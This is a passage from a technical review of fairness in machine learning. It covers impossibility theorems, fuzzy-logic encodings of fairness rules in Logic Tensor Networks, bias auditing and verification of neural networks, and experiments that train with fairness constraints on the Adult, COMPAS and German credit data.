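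Equalized odds also conflicts with predictive parity. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that if two groups have different rates of repayment, an imperfect classifier cannot have the same predictive reliability and the same two error rates in both. Suppose the bank finds 80% of the creditworthy people in each group, and 80% of its loans in each group are repaid. In A it approves 48 people who repay and 12 who default. In B it approves 32 who repay and eight who default. The false positive rate is 12 out of 40 in A, or 0.30, and eight out of 60 in B, or 0.13, so an applicant who will default is more than twice as likely to get a loan in A.

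In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. They considered three requirements. Scores should be *calibrated* in each group, so that 70% of the people in the group who score 0.7 repay. The average score of people who will repay should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who will default. No scoring method can meet all three requirements unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same repayment rate.

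The bank's numbers show why. Let g be the average score of people who will repay and h the average score of people who will default. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to the number of people in it who repay:

60g + 40h = 60 (group A)

40g + 60h = 40 (group B)

The only solution is g = 1 and h = 0, which is perfect prediction.

These proofs leave the choice of definition to people. They also mean that an engineer can write a set of fairness constraints that no useful model satisfies. If the constraints are soft, training will still produce a model, but it will violate some of them, and the engineer may not notice the conflict.

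### Equal scores that count as unequal

Choosing a definition doesn't settle what training will optimise. Heilmann and colleagues train a Logic Tensor Network for counterfactual fairness with the formula

∀x ∀x′ ( D(x) ↔ D(x′) )

where x is a person in the data, x′ is that person's estimated counterfactual and D is the classifier. They use the operators that Badreddine and colleagues recommend, so "if and only if" becomes the product of two "if" statements:

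(1 − u + uv) × (1 − v + uv)

As with the loan rule, this version favours confident scores over equal ones. If a woman and her male counterfactual both score 0.5, each bracket is 0.75 and the formula is true to degree 0.56. If they score 0.9 and 0.8, the brackets are 0.82 and 0.92 and the formula is true to degree 0.75. Semantic loss also favours the unequal pair, with a loss of 0.30 compared with 0.69 for the equal pair.

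Rinaldi and Serafini (2026), in *sLTN*, state that in any sensible version of "if and only if", a statement should be fully equivalent to itself, whatever its degree of truth. The product version has this property only when the degree is exactly 0 or 1. Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, took "P if and only if not-not-P", which is always true in ordinary logic, and averaged its degree of truth over every possible value of P. With the product operators, the average is 0.70.

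The fault comes from treating the two scores as chances in two separate lotteries, which semantic loss does explicitly. Two applicants with a 50% chance each will both win a quarter of the time and both lose a quarter of the time, so their results match half the time. But counterfactual fairness requires the chances to be equal, not the results to match, so scores of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy it perfectly. A bank with a cut-off doesn't decide by chance, so it gives two people with the same score the same decision every time.

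Heilmann and colleagues write that a satisfaction level of 1 corresponds to counterfactual fairness for everyone in the data. With graded scores, a level of 1 does imply that every person matches their counterfactual, but a model can be counterfactually fair without reaching 1. If it gave everyone and their counterfactual a score of 0.5, it would meet the definition exactly, yet its satisfaction level would be only 0.56. They also note that if the predictions are plain yes or no and p is 1, the satisfaction level is the share of people whom the model treats the same as their counterfactuals. That helps when checking a finished model's decisions, but during training the network works with graded scores.

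An equality rule can therefore change the scores of people whom the model already treats equally. If a woman and her counterfactual both score 0.4, the formula is true to degree 0.58. Lowering both scores to 0.2 raises that to 0.71. If both score 0.6, raising the scores also makes the formula more true. The rule makes the network's predictions more confident in whichever direction they already lean, which hurts people just below the cut-off by lowering their scores.

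Researchers disagree about how serious this is for semantic loss. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that when a network predicts its outputs independently, the loss reaches its minimum only if the network assigns some of them a probability of 0 or 1. Given the rule that a red and a green light are never both on, the network learns to give one of them zero probability of being on, without any evidence about which one is off. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that the problem comes from training only on examples that satisfy the rule. They did not see the effect in networks trained on both pictures of lights that obeyed the rule and pictures that broke it.

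Their remedy is hard to apply to fairness. A picture can show two lights that are both on and be labelled that way. But a fairness rule must hold for every applicant and counterfactual, so the training data contain no pairs for which unequal treatment is the right answer, and engineers have only the one-sided loss to work with.

### Parity written with "for all"

Statistical parity is harder to translate, because it concerns rates and ordinary logic has no symbol for a rate. Greco and colleagues write it as

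∀x ( Priv(x) → C(x) ) ↔ ∀x ( Unpriv(x) → C(x) )

where Priv and Unpriv mark the privileged and unprivileged groups and C is the classifier. Read as ordinary logic, the formula says that the bank approves everyone in one group if and only if it approves everyone in the other. A bank that approved 99 of 100 people in A and one of 100 in B would satisfy it, because both halves are false.

The formula comes closer to parity in a Logic Tensor Network because "for all" becomes an average. With p = 1, and averaging only over the members of each group, each half of the formula has a truth value equal to its group's average score, so the formula compares the two groups' averages.

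Each half of the formula must average only over its own group. As printed, each half averages over everyone in the data and counts as fully true for people outside the group. Suppose A has 150 applicants and B has 50, and the bank refuses 25 from each. Both halves are then true to degree 0.875, although the bank has approved 83% of A and 50% of B. When group sizes differ, the printed formula equalises the number of refusals instead of the rate. Greco and colleagues' trained models reached nearly equal rates, which suggests that their program averages within groups or balances them. Badreddine and colleagues' guarded quantifier avoids the problem.

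The choice of "if and only if" matters here too. With the product operators, the parity formula is true to degree 0.56 when both groups have approval rates of 50%, 0.54 at the bank's rates of 60% and 40%, and 0.75 at rates of 90% and 80%. The bank's 20-point gap lowers the degree of truth by only 0.02, so a network trained on this formula could improve its satisfaction level mainly by approving more people from both groups.

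Two groups can also have the same average score but different approval rates. If everyone in B scores 0.45, while 45 people in A score 1 and the other 55 score 0, both averages are 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank approves 45 people from A and nobody from B.

### Better measures of equality

Engineers can replace the product version of "if and only if". Rinaldi and Serafini's software offers 1 − |u − v|, which depends only on the gap between two scores. It also lets engineers build "if and only if" from other versions of "if". The Goguen version makes two scores as equivalent as the smaller divided by the larger. The Gödel version gives the smaller score itself, or 1 if the scores are identical. Heilmann and colleagues use a separate equality predicate for models that predict a score instead of a yes or no:

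Eq(u, v) = 1 / (1 + 0.5(u − v)²)

| Two scores | Product | Goguen | Gödel | 1 − \|u − v\| | Eq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

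All four alternatives give identical scores the top value of 1, but each has a weakness. Gödel can drop from 1 to 0.50 when one of the scores moves by 0.01, so in practice it rewards high scores much as the product does. Goguen penalizes the same gap more between low scores than between high ones, so its value depends on whether the engineer writes the rule about approvals or refusals. Approval chances of 0.20 and 0.10 get 0.50, but the equivalent refusal chances of 0.80 and 0.90 get 0.89.

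Eq is the most lenient. It gives 0.67 to a pair with scores of 1 and 0, the most unequal treatment possible on this scale. Heilmann and colleagues warn that very different situations can produce the same satisfaction level under Eq. With p = 1, ten pairs that each differ by 0.1 have the same average as nine identical pairs and one that differs by about 0.32.

The simple difference, 1 − |u − v|, fits the definition of counterfactual fairness best, but it compares scores rather than decisions. It gives 0.90 to scores of 0.55 and 0.45, which fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, and also to scores of 0.90 and 0.80, which fall on the same side. Any measure that changes gradually will have some version of this problem, because the decision changes abruptly at the cut-off.

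A measure that preserves logical truths may also be worse for training. The simple difference is what "if and only if" becomes in Łukasiewicz logic, another kind of fuzzy logic. Medina Grespan and colleagues found that Łukasiewicz logic preserved logical truths best of the four versions they compared. They then trained networks to read handwritten digits and work out sums and products, using rules to connect the two tasks. With 25,000 labelled digits, the networks got 82.3% of the arithmetic right with Łukasiewicz logic, 90.1% with the product operators and 91.8% with Goguen. They recommend Goguen, but they tested it on digits, where favouring confident answers does little harm.

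*NeSySpec* (2026), which describes a system for auditing aircraft specifications, gives a reason to keep the product version of "if". Unlike the Goguen and Łukasiewicz versions, the product version still passes a training signal to the "then" part when that part is already at least as true as the "if" part. This matters less for a rule about equality, which contains an "if" in each direction. Whenever the two scores differ, one of these two "if" statements is less than fully true and supplies a signal.

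Researchers disagree more sharply about the Gödel version. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) calls it a poor performer because it can only make the "then" part truer, never the "if" part less true. Greco and colleagues choose it for that reason. In "if x is privileged, the bank approves x", training cannot change who is privileged, so the only useful correction is to the approval. Their argument covers the two inner "if" statements of the parity formula, but not the "if and only if" between them, where training can change both sides.

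Papantonis and Belle (2020), in *On Constraint Definability in Tractable Probabilistic Models*, avoid fuzzy logic altogether. They use *sum-product networks*, which represent the joint probability of all the features and outcomes through layers of additions and multiplications. A program can read any probability it needs directly from such a network, so parity can remain an equation between probabilities. Multiplying out the fractions gives

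P(approve, A) × P(B) = P(approve, B) × P(A)

For the perfect predictor, which approves 60 people in one group and 40 in the other, the left side is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. With 50 approvals in each group, both sides are 0.125. Papantonis and Belle prove that, for two yes-or-no variables, such a requirement is equivalent to two equations in the network's weights. Training can then treat the equations as hard constraints or penalties.

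This makes the formula match the definition, but only for models whose probabilities a program can compute in this way, which excludes most neural networks. The equation also holds only for the model's own probabilities, so if the model describes group B inaccurately, the bank's real approval rates can still differ between groups.

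## Finding bias by querying and verifying a model

A fairness formula can also be used to check a model without changing it. Some checks cover only past decisions, others cover the applicants in a dataset, and a few cover every possible applicant. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) treats all such auditing as a search for a *witness*, which is a pair of people, a subgroup or a region of possible inputs that violates a fairness criterion as severely as possible. One genuine witness shows that the criterion fails. If the search finds none, the model may be fair, or the search may have been too narrow.

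### Mining past decisions for rules

In 2008, Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published what *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) describes as apparently one of the first papers on discrimination-aware data mining. Their method searches records of past decisions for rules that disadvantage a group. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) gives the form of these rules as

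A, B → C

where A is a protected group, B is a context and C is a bad outcome, such as a refused loan. The arrow here describes a tendency in the records and allows exceptions.

Suppose a bank refused 20 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men from Mary's neighbourhood. The *selection lift*, the ratio of the women's refusal rate to the men's, is 2. The *odds lift*, the ratio of the women's odds of refusal (20 to 30) to the men's (10 to 40), is 2.67. If the bank refused 10 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men in the rest of the city, it refused 30 out of 100 of each sex overall. A search that tries each neighbourhood as a context would find a disparity that a citywide comparison would miss.

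A high lift shows that the gap exists in the records, but not why. The women in that neighbourhood may have had larger debts. The lift also describes the bank's past decisions, so to study a model, an analyst has to run the search on the model's decisions instead. If the search finds nothing, small groups may still be at a disadvantage, because the program keeps only rules that apply to many records. The method also counts a rule as potentially discriminatory only if it names a protected group, so it doesn't count a rule that refuses everyone from one postcode, even if almost all the residents belong to group B.

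Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence*, search a model's decisions for the group it treats worst, without choosing the group beforehand. They score a group by the favourable rate among everyone else minus the favourable rate within the group. If any set of people could count as a group, the worst-treated one would be everyone the model refused, with a score of 1. Their program therefore considers only groups that a simple formula can define using sensitive attributes listed by the analyst, and then describes the result with a small decision tree. Because the program looks for the largest gap among many possible groups, it will usually find some gap even in a fair model, so the size of the gap and the size of the group both matter.

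### Measuring how well a trained network satisfies a formula

With a Logic Tensor Network, an analyst can write a new formula after training and calculate its satisfaction level. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez write the loan rule as such a query, where G is the model's decision:

∀x ∀y ( Risk(x) = Risk(y) → ( G(x) ↔ G(y) ) )

x and y are meant to come from different groups, but the printed formula doesn't mention groups. A low satisfaction level could therefore occur because the model treats people with the same risk differently within each group, even without bias between groups.

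Adding the groups to the formula does not fully solve this, because "if and only if" can still favour unequal treatment, as it does in training. If the bank approves half of the medium-risk applicants in each group, half of the pairs with one person from A and one from B get matching decisions, so the satisfaction level at p = 1 is 0.5. With approval rates of 90% and 60%, the level rises to 0.58.

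A high level is more informative. When 95% of the pairs in a risk category match, the two groups' approval rates in that category differ by at most five percentage points. This holds only if the level averages over pairs that meet the condition and each decision is yes or no.

The meaning of 0.95 also depends on p. For a rule that applies to each person separately, a level of 0.95 over 10,000 people means the model breaks the rule for 500 of them if p is 1, but for only 25 if p is 2. The 500 could be every member of a group that makes up 5% of the applicants. Whatever p is, the level describes only the people in the dataset, so it may not hold for new applicants who differ from them.

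Heilmann and colleagues suggest that a refused applicant could query whether there is a similar person in their subgroup who got a different outcome. In ordinary logic, one such person is enough to make the answer "yes". A Logic Tensor Network computes "there exists" as another kind of average. If one person out of 1,000 fits the description perfectly and nobody else fits it at all, the statement is true to degree 0.001 at p = 1 and 0.03 at p = 2.

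In their examples from the Adult income data, this query's satisfaction levels ranged from 0.22 for a white man to 0.37 for an Asian or Pacific Islander woman. The levels for men and women are hard to compare because the researchers used a threshold of 3 for men and 5 for women. The matching person is more useful than the satisfaction level. A white man of 23, unmarried and working as a clerk in state government, was matched with an otherwise similar man who was 24 and married, and the model predicted a high income only for the married man. This gives the first man something specific to challenge, though he still has to argue that marriage should not affect the prediction.

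### Comparing the changes that would reverse a refusal

A *counterfactual explanation* is a smallest change to a person's record that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. Heilmann and colleagues build on work by Goethals and colleagues (2024), who compared these explanations between groups. In the Adult data, "husband" was an explanation for women more often than for men, meaning that more women would have moved into the high-income class if their record had said "husband".

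This is a reason to look more closely at the model, but the imbalance has more than one possible cause. The model may favour husbands, which would benefit men. But a man who is already a husband cannot receive that explanation, so women would get it more often even if the model gave "husband" the same weight for everyone. The altered record also describes a female husband, a combination that hardly occurs in the data, so little evidence supports the model's prediction for it.

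Heilmann and colleagues automate the comparison. For each person with an unfavourable prediction, their program changes one feature at a time, trying up to ten common values, and records which changes reverse the prediction. It then compares how often these reversals in each group involve features that people cannot reasonably change, such as marital status or country of birth. If the frequencies differ by more than a threshold (0.1 for the COMPAS reoffending data and 0.01 for Adult), the program writes a new rule and the researchers retrain the model on it.

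On COMPAS, the program found an imbalance in age for Black defendants. Under the resulting rule, if a Black defendant has an unfavourable prediction, changing their age must not change it. The rule restricts the use of age for one group only, and a person has to decide whether that is justified. On Adult, the program flagged race, marital status and native country for men but not for women. Goethals and colleagues got a different result on the same dataset, so an analyst who relied on only one of the results would get a different picture of whom the model disadvantages depending on which one they used.

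When the program finds no imbalance, it has shown only that changing a single feature does not produce a difference above the threshold. A model that penalises a combination of two features could still pass.

### Proving that no biased pair exists

*On the Reasons Behind Decisions* (Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth, 2020) defines bias so that a computer can check for it by logic alone. A decision is biased if changing only the person's protected attributes would change the decision. A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision.

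For example, suppose a bank approves people with high incomes who either have low debts or belong to group A:

Approve(x) ↔ HighIncome(x) ∧ ( LowDebt(x) ∨ A(x) )

The approval of a group A applicant with a high income and high debts is biased, because the bank would refuse the same person if they were in group B. If the applicant had low debts, the approval would not be biased.

Darwiche and Hirth also show how to find bias from the *sufficient reasons* for a decision. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and from which no fact can be removed without losing that guarantee. The applicant with low debts has two sufficient reasons: high income with low debts, and high income with membership of group A. A decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it includes a protected attribute, so this approval is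 unbiased. Even so, the second reason shows that the classifier is biased, because it includes group membership only if the bank refuses some high earners for belonging to group B.

The definition doesn't distinguish favourable from unfavourable treatment, or justified from unjustified, so a model that gives group B a lower cut-off to correct for past prejudice also counts as biased.

For a neural network, the corresponding rule is that any two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute get the same output. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) describes two main ways to prove such a rule. One is to translate the network into a logical formula and add the opposite of the rule, namely that some pair of inputs differs only in the protected attribute and gets different outputs. A program called a solver then looks for numbers that make the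 whole formula true. Any numbers it finds describe a pair that breaks the rule. If it proves that none exist, the rule holds for every possible input.

The other way is to calculate ranges. In *FairQuant*, Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) illustrate this with a tiny hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, years of experience from 0 to 5, and sex. There are 30 combinations of score and experience, and each gives a pair of applicants, one woman and one man. The network accepts an applicant if its output is above zero.

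Their program first calculates that the output lies between −0.2 and 2.64 for women and between −0.8 and 2.37 for men. Both ranges include zero, so they don't show whether any pair matches. The program then splits the applicants by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, both ranges are entirely above zero, so the network accepts everyone with those scores and 12 of the 30 pairs are certain to match. Another split proves that the six pairs with a score of 3 also match. The remaining 12 pairs are few enough to check by hand. Six match, and in the other six the network accepts the woman and rejects the man.

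Before that last step, the program had certified 60% of the pairs, although 80% of them match. The certified share is a guaranteed minimum for the true share, and further splitting can raise it.

The calculated ranges always include the true outputs but are often too wide, which is a particular problem when comparing two people. If two outputs both lie between −1 and 1 but are never more than 0.1 apart, the separate ranges still allow a difference of 2. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, reduce this error by tracking the difference between the two calculations at each neuron. They tested the method on whether similar inputs get similar outputs, not on fairness, and it can still raise false alarms. An analyst can check an alarm by running the flagged pair through the network.

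### How large the verified networks are

*Fairify* (2022) uses a solver, and makes the problem smaller by splitting the possible inputs into parts and removing neurons that have no effect within a part. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, report that of 25 networks checked this way, 19 were unfair and six remained undecided. Kim and colleagues later found rule-breaking pairs in all 25, and in seven more networks they trained themselves. By Darwiche and Hirth's definition, all 32 networks are biased.

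A yes-or-no answer is of little use for comparing models if they all fail, so later work measures how much of a model is fair. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) test people from the Adult data one at a time and count those for whom they can prove that changing the protected attribute makes no difference. *FairZK* (2025) handles much larger models by instead proving a model's score on a fairness measure. Its *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company do this without revealing the model.

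| Work | What the proof covers | Model size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fairify* | all possible inputs | up to a few hundred neurons | none of 25 networks passed |
| Kim and colleagues | a share of all possible inputs | up to 10,000 neurons | 19% to 99.8% certified |
| Tumlin and colleagues | each tested person | 24 and 50 neurons | 89% and 87% certified |
| *FairZK* | a fairness score | 47 million parameters | proof took 343 seconds |

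The number of input features also affects how hard a network is to verify, because each extra feature multiplies the number of possible people. Kim and colleagues certified 98% of inputs in under two minutes for their network of 10,000 neurons, which used six features from COMPAS. For a network of 128 neurons that used 13 features from Adult, they certified only 19% in about four minutes. The kind of network matters too. Tumlin and colleagues' tool does not yet support networks with attention layers, which large language models depend on.

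A share of all possible inputs is also different from a share of real people. One of Kim and colleagues' networks predicts credit risk from a German dataset of 1,000 people, but the network's features allow more than 435 trillion combinations. They calculate their percentages as if every combination were equally likely, although they say the method could use a realistic distribution instead.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) measured bias both on datasets and on randomly generated inputs. In a COMPAS network, changing a person's age could reverse the prediction for 45% of the people in the dataset but only 11% of the random inputs. In a network trained on bank marketing data, the figures were 1% and 7%. A certificate for random inputs can therefore make a model look more or less biased than it is for the people it will be used on.

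Xie and colleagues point out that the pairs a verifier finds are also often unlike any real data, and so of little value. They propose letting the rule refer to a second network, which could, for example, recognise realistic inputs. The proof would then cover only inputs that the second network accepts. If that network learned from data with few people from group B, it might wrongly exclude some of them.

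Checking one person at a time avoids imaginary applicants, but the proof covers only the people checked. Ma and colleagues adjusted their networks until they could prove that the protected attribute made no difference to the predictions for 100 chosen people. Across the full datasets, changing the attribute could still reverse the prediction for an average of 0.4% of people, down from 10.6%.

The result also depends on how similar two people must be for the rule to apply. Tumlin and colleagues certified 89% of people for their smaller network when only the protected attribute could change. When the other features could also shift by up to 0.10 on the scale they used, the share fell to 22%. Part of that fall may not reflect discrimination, because a slightly higher income can take someone over the cut-off.

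Proving that two groups have equal approval rates requires another kind of method, because the rates depend on how common each type of applicant is. Researchers have verified group fairness with tools that combine logic and probability, but the result holds only for the population that the analyst describes.

### What the analyst must supply

In their 2021 experiments, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, to find imbalances, then applied logical constraints to address them. They write that existing explanation methods "could identify but not fix fairness issues", and present the constraints as the way to fix them. Supporters of neurosymbolic methods make the broader claim that logic can identify bias as well as remove it.

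The methods in this section can find details that nobody suspected, such as the neighbourhood where women fare worse, the importance of "husband", or the pair of applicants who get different decisions. But each method needs someone to specify first which characteristics are protected. Bajaj and colleagues note that common auditing tools, including AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool, also require the user to supply a group or a set of sensitive attributes.

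Testing protected attributes only one at a time can miss much of a model's bias. In Ma and colleagues' COMPAS network, changing gender alone could reverse the prediction for 1.8% of people, and changing race alone for 8.8%. When either or both could change, the figure rose to 16.9%. At least 6% of people would therefore get a different prediction only if both attributes changed, and separate tests of gender and race would miss them.

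Most of the methods also require knowing which group each person belongs to. A verifier doesn't need these records, because it works from the network and the range of values that each feature can take. But its proof is informative only if the network uses the protected attribute as an input. If a bank deletes that column, the rule holds automatically, whether or not the network relies on proxies. To check for proxies, the bank has to know which applicants belong to group B.

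## Removing bias by training on fairness constraints

Three of the four methods that Kestel and Kern count as explicitly neurosymbolic train a Logic Tensor Network on a fairness rule. The fourth, ProbLog4Fairness, describes how the bias got into the data. The first three reportedly make predictions fairer, mostly with little loss of accuracy. To judge how much the logic contributed, a reader needs to compare each network with the same network trained without the rule, and with a network trained on an ordinary penalty that has the same aim.

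### Matching men and women by risk class

The 2021 experiments by Wagner and d'Avila Garcez used the Adult income data, the German credit data and the COMPAS reoffending data. According to *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023), the protected attribute was gender in the first two and race in COMPAS. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez first trained a network without any fairness rule and used its scores to sort men and women into corresponding risk classes. They then added a rule for each class and continued training. In the credit example, if a woman in a class defaults, a man in the matching class should default too, and vice versa. They explain that when the "for all" in the rule is a plain average, the network should predict default equally often for both groups.

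The disparity between groups fell, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of an existing neural network method.

The effect of such a rule depends on how the researchers match the classes. If they put everyone with a score between 0.6 and 0.8 in one class, the men and women in it already have similar scores, so the rule changes little. If they match by rank, pairing the safest fifth of women with the safest fifth of men, the rule makes the two groups' scores similar at every rank and brings the groups close to parity. The fall in disparity suggests that they used something closer to matching by rank. The rule would then go further than the loan rule, which allows a 20-point difference in approvals if the groups differ in risk.

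Greco and colleagues report that the version of the LTN software they used is no longer available, so repeating the experiments exactly would be difficult.

### Choosing the operators and the weight

Greco and colleagues trained a small network on the same three datasets with their parity formula. On Adult, they gradually raised the formula's weight, and at about 2.7 men and women received favourable predictions at almost the same rate. Every version of "if" they tried could achieve this, but only the Gödel version did so without noticeably reducing accuracy. The best value of p was 1, which makes "for all" a plain average. With a high p, training concentrates on a few extreme cases at each step.

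The table gives their results for the best weight on each dataset. The gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Reported gap without the rule | Gap with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.805 | 0.823 | 0.200 | 0.012 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | 0.643 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| German credit | 0.675 | 0.699 | 0.067 | 0.021 |

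The gaps "without the rule" match the gaps the paper reports for the original data to three decimal places. A network that gets a fifth of its Adult predictions wrong is unlikely to reproduce the gap in the labels exactly, let alone on all three datasets. The table therefore shows that the gaps are smaller in the trained networks' predictions than in the data, but not how much of the reduction is due to the rule.

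The German result is weaker still. Of the 1,000 people in that dataset, 700 are good credit risks, so a bank that approved everyone would have an accuracy of 0.70 and no gap. The network trained on the rule does slightly worse on both measures. The dataset is also small. The test set is a fifth of it and includes only about 60 women, so changing one woman's prediction moves the women's approval rate by more than 1.5 percentage points.

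On Adult, the network is clearly better than a constant answer, and surprisingly, equalising the rates does not lower its accuracy. Even the best predictor has to make some mistakes to reach parity. About a third of the people in Adult are women, and closing a 20-point gap with as few mistakes as possible means giving the wrong answer for a fifth of them, or 6.5% of everyone, which limits accuracy to 93.5%. A network that is right 82% of the time is well below that limit, so training can equalise the rates by changing which mistakes it makes, though a better predictor would have less room to do this.

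Greco and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved because the rule stops the network from fitting the training data too closely. Tuning may also explain some of the gain, since they report the weight that worked best for each dataset, and the network without the rule had no weight to tune.

They compared their method with other published ones by taking the results from the original papers rather than running the methods again. On Adult, the method in *FNNC* (2018) reached more equal rates and the LTN was more accurate. FNNC uses no logic. It computes the gap between the two groups' average scores in each batch of training cases,

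| average score in A − average score in B |

and limits it with a multiplier, much as Chamon and Ribeiro do. This avoids the choice of fuzzy operators, but an engineer can still write the wrong formula. For false positives, *FNNC* prints a version that divides by everyone in the group instead of by the people who should be refused. Suppose two groups of 100 contain 40 and 60 people who will default, and the bank wrongly approves 20% of the defaulters in each. The false positive rates are equal, but the printed formula gives 0.08 and 0.12 and penalises the difference.

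### Training with counterfactual people

Heilmann and colleagues tested counterfactual fairness on Adult, COMPAS and Lawschool, a dataset of law school applicants. They first estimated a counterfactual version of each person with a different sex (or race, for COMPAS). They then trained an LTN for 1,500 rounds on the recorded outcomes before adding their counterfactual fairness rule. In another version, they wrote a separate copy of the rule for each subgroup, such as Black women.

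They measured unfairness by the average squared difference between a person's prediction and their counterfactual's. For yes-or-no predictions, this is the share of people whose prediction would change. The last column of the table shows an ordinary network trained on both the real and the counterfactual people, without a rule.

| Measure | LTN, no fairness rule | LTN, one rule for everyone | LTN, rules for subgroups | Ordinary network with counterfactual data |
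|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: accuracy | 0.782 | 0.758 | 0.812 | 0.825 |
| Adult: unfairness | 0.160 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.074 |
| COMPAS: accuracy | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.651 | 0.661 |
| COMPAS: unfairness | 0.156 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Lawschool: prediction error | 0.767 | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Lawschool: unfairness | 0.096 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

The rule reduced unfairness by more than half on every dataset. On Adult, however, the network with one rule for everyone is no better than a model that always predicts a low income. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so that model would be right 76% of the time, and its prediction would never change with a person's sex. The network with subgroup rules is better than that model.

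Most of the improvement is possible without logic. On all three datasets, the ordinary network with counterfactual data achieves at least three quarters of the reduction in bias that the subgroup rules achieve, measured from the LTN with no fairness rule. That starting point is not quite the same for both, because the ordinary network has a different loss. The rules seem to provide a real further reduction, but the ordinary network predicts better on Adult and Lawschool.

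Two other methods did much worse on Adult. One, which adds an ordinary fairness penalty to the loss, scored 0.216 for unfairness, and DCEVAE, which tries to separate the features that sex influences from the rest, scored 0.109. These scores are weak evidence about the value of logic, because Heilmann and colleagues tested every method on the counterfactuals they had used to train the LTN. The other two methods generate their own counterfactual people, and Heilmann and colleagues acknowledge that a method tends to do best on its own counterfactuals. The penalty method scored worse than an LTN with no fairness rule, which suggests that the mismatch between training and test counterfactuals was serious. They also had to change DCEVAE's published code to make it run, and their results differ from those its developers reported.

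Average results can hide differences between subgroups. With one rule for everyone in the Adult dataset, white men, the largest subgroup, gained the most. Most groups of women gained only slightly, and women in the "other" ethnic category became worse off. Separate rules for subgroups mostly prevented this and lowered average unfairness from 0.065 to 0.055, but unfairness in the worst subgroup rose from 0.066 to 0.084.

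Adding more rules can have similar side effects. In COMPAS, the rule against using age for Black defendants lowered unfairness from 0.047 to 0.032, but it also lowered accuracy from 0.675 to 0.645. The gap between Black and white defendants in the importance of prior offences grew as well. In one run on Adult, adding three such rules in succession lowered average unfairness from 0.063 to 0.050 but nearly doubled it in the worst subgroup, from 0.073 to 0.139.

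### The same aim without logic

Kestel and Kern made the most direct comparison between a logical rule and an ordinary penalty. They used data from the American Community Survey to predict whether people with low incomes have public health insurance. After training a network in the usual way, they continued training one copy with an LTN loss and another with a cross-entropy penalty. Both discouraged the network from changing its prediction when a person's recorded race changed.

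| Network | Accuracy | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.791 | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| LTN loss | 0.792 | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| Cross-entropy penalty | 0.794 | 0.091 | 0.047 |

They found no notable difference between the two approaches. About two thirds of the original gap in favourable predictions remained in both, which is not surprising, since the counterfactuals changed only the race column, not any proxies for it. The results don't show how well either network met the rule it was trained on, because all the fairness measures compare groups.

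The cross-entropy penalty, as printed, has the same flaw as the product version of "if and only if": it can penalize equal scores more than unequal ones. Two scores of 0.5 have a loss of 0.69, while scores of 0.9 and 0.8 have a loss of 0.36. The LTN loss measured equality by exp(−(u − v)²), which is highest whenever two scores are the same. The results were still very close, which suggests that the flaw did little harm to these averages, though it could matter to individuals near the cut-off.

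The cross-entropy penalty mainly moved the disadvantaged group's predictions towards those of the advantaged group, while the LTN loss moved both groups' predictions towards the middle. This difference would matter to a bank's customers, because the LTN loss lowers some people's scores, but the usual fairness measures don't capture it.

Kestel and Kern argue for LTNs on convenience rather than performance. Someone who wants a new rule can write it in logic instead of working out a new penalty. This helps a bank that wants to try several definitions of fairness. But Greco and colleagues got good results only after choosing the right operators, the right p and a different weight for each dataset, so whoever writes the rule still needs someone who understands the mathematics.

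Another approach applies logic to how a model uses its features rather than to its decisions. *Logic Constraints to Feature Importances* (2021) limits how much race can contribute to a prediction on the Adult data. Stronger limits increased fairness, especially when they also covered features correlated with race. At similar accuracy, the method produced more equal error rates than deleting the race feature, dropping members of the overrepresented group from the training data, or giving some people more weight in training.

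A hard constraint may not do better than a penalty. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a final layer that changes a network's raw scores as little as possible so that different groups have almost the same average. In tests where networks judged from photographs of faces whether people were smiling or how old they were, every method satisfied the fairness constraints, including those that used only a penalty.

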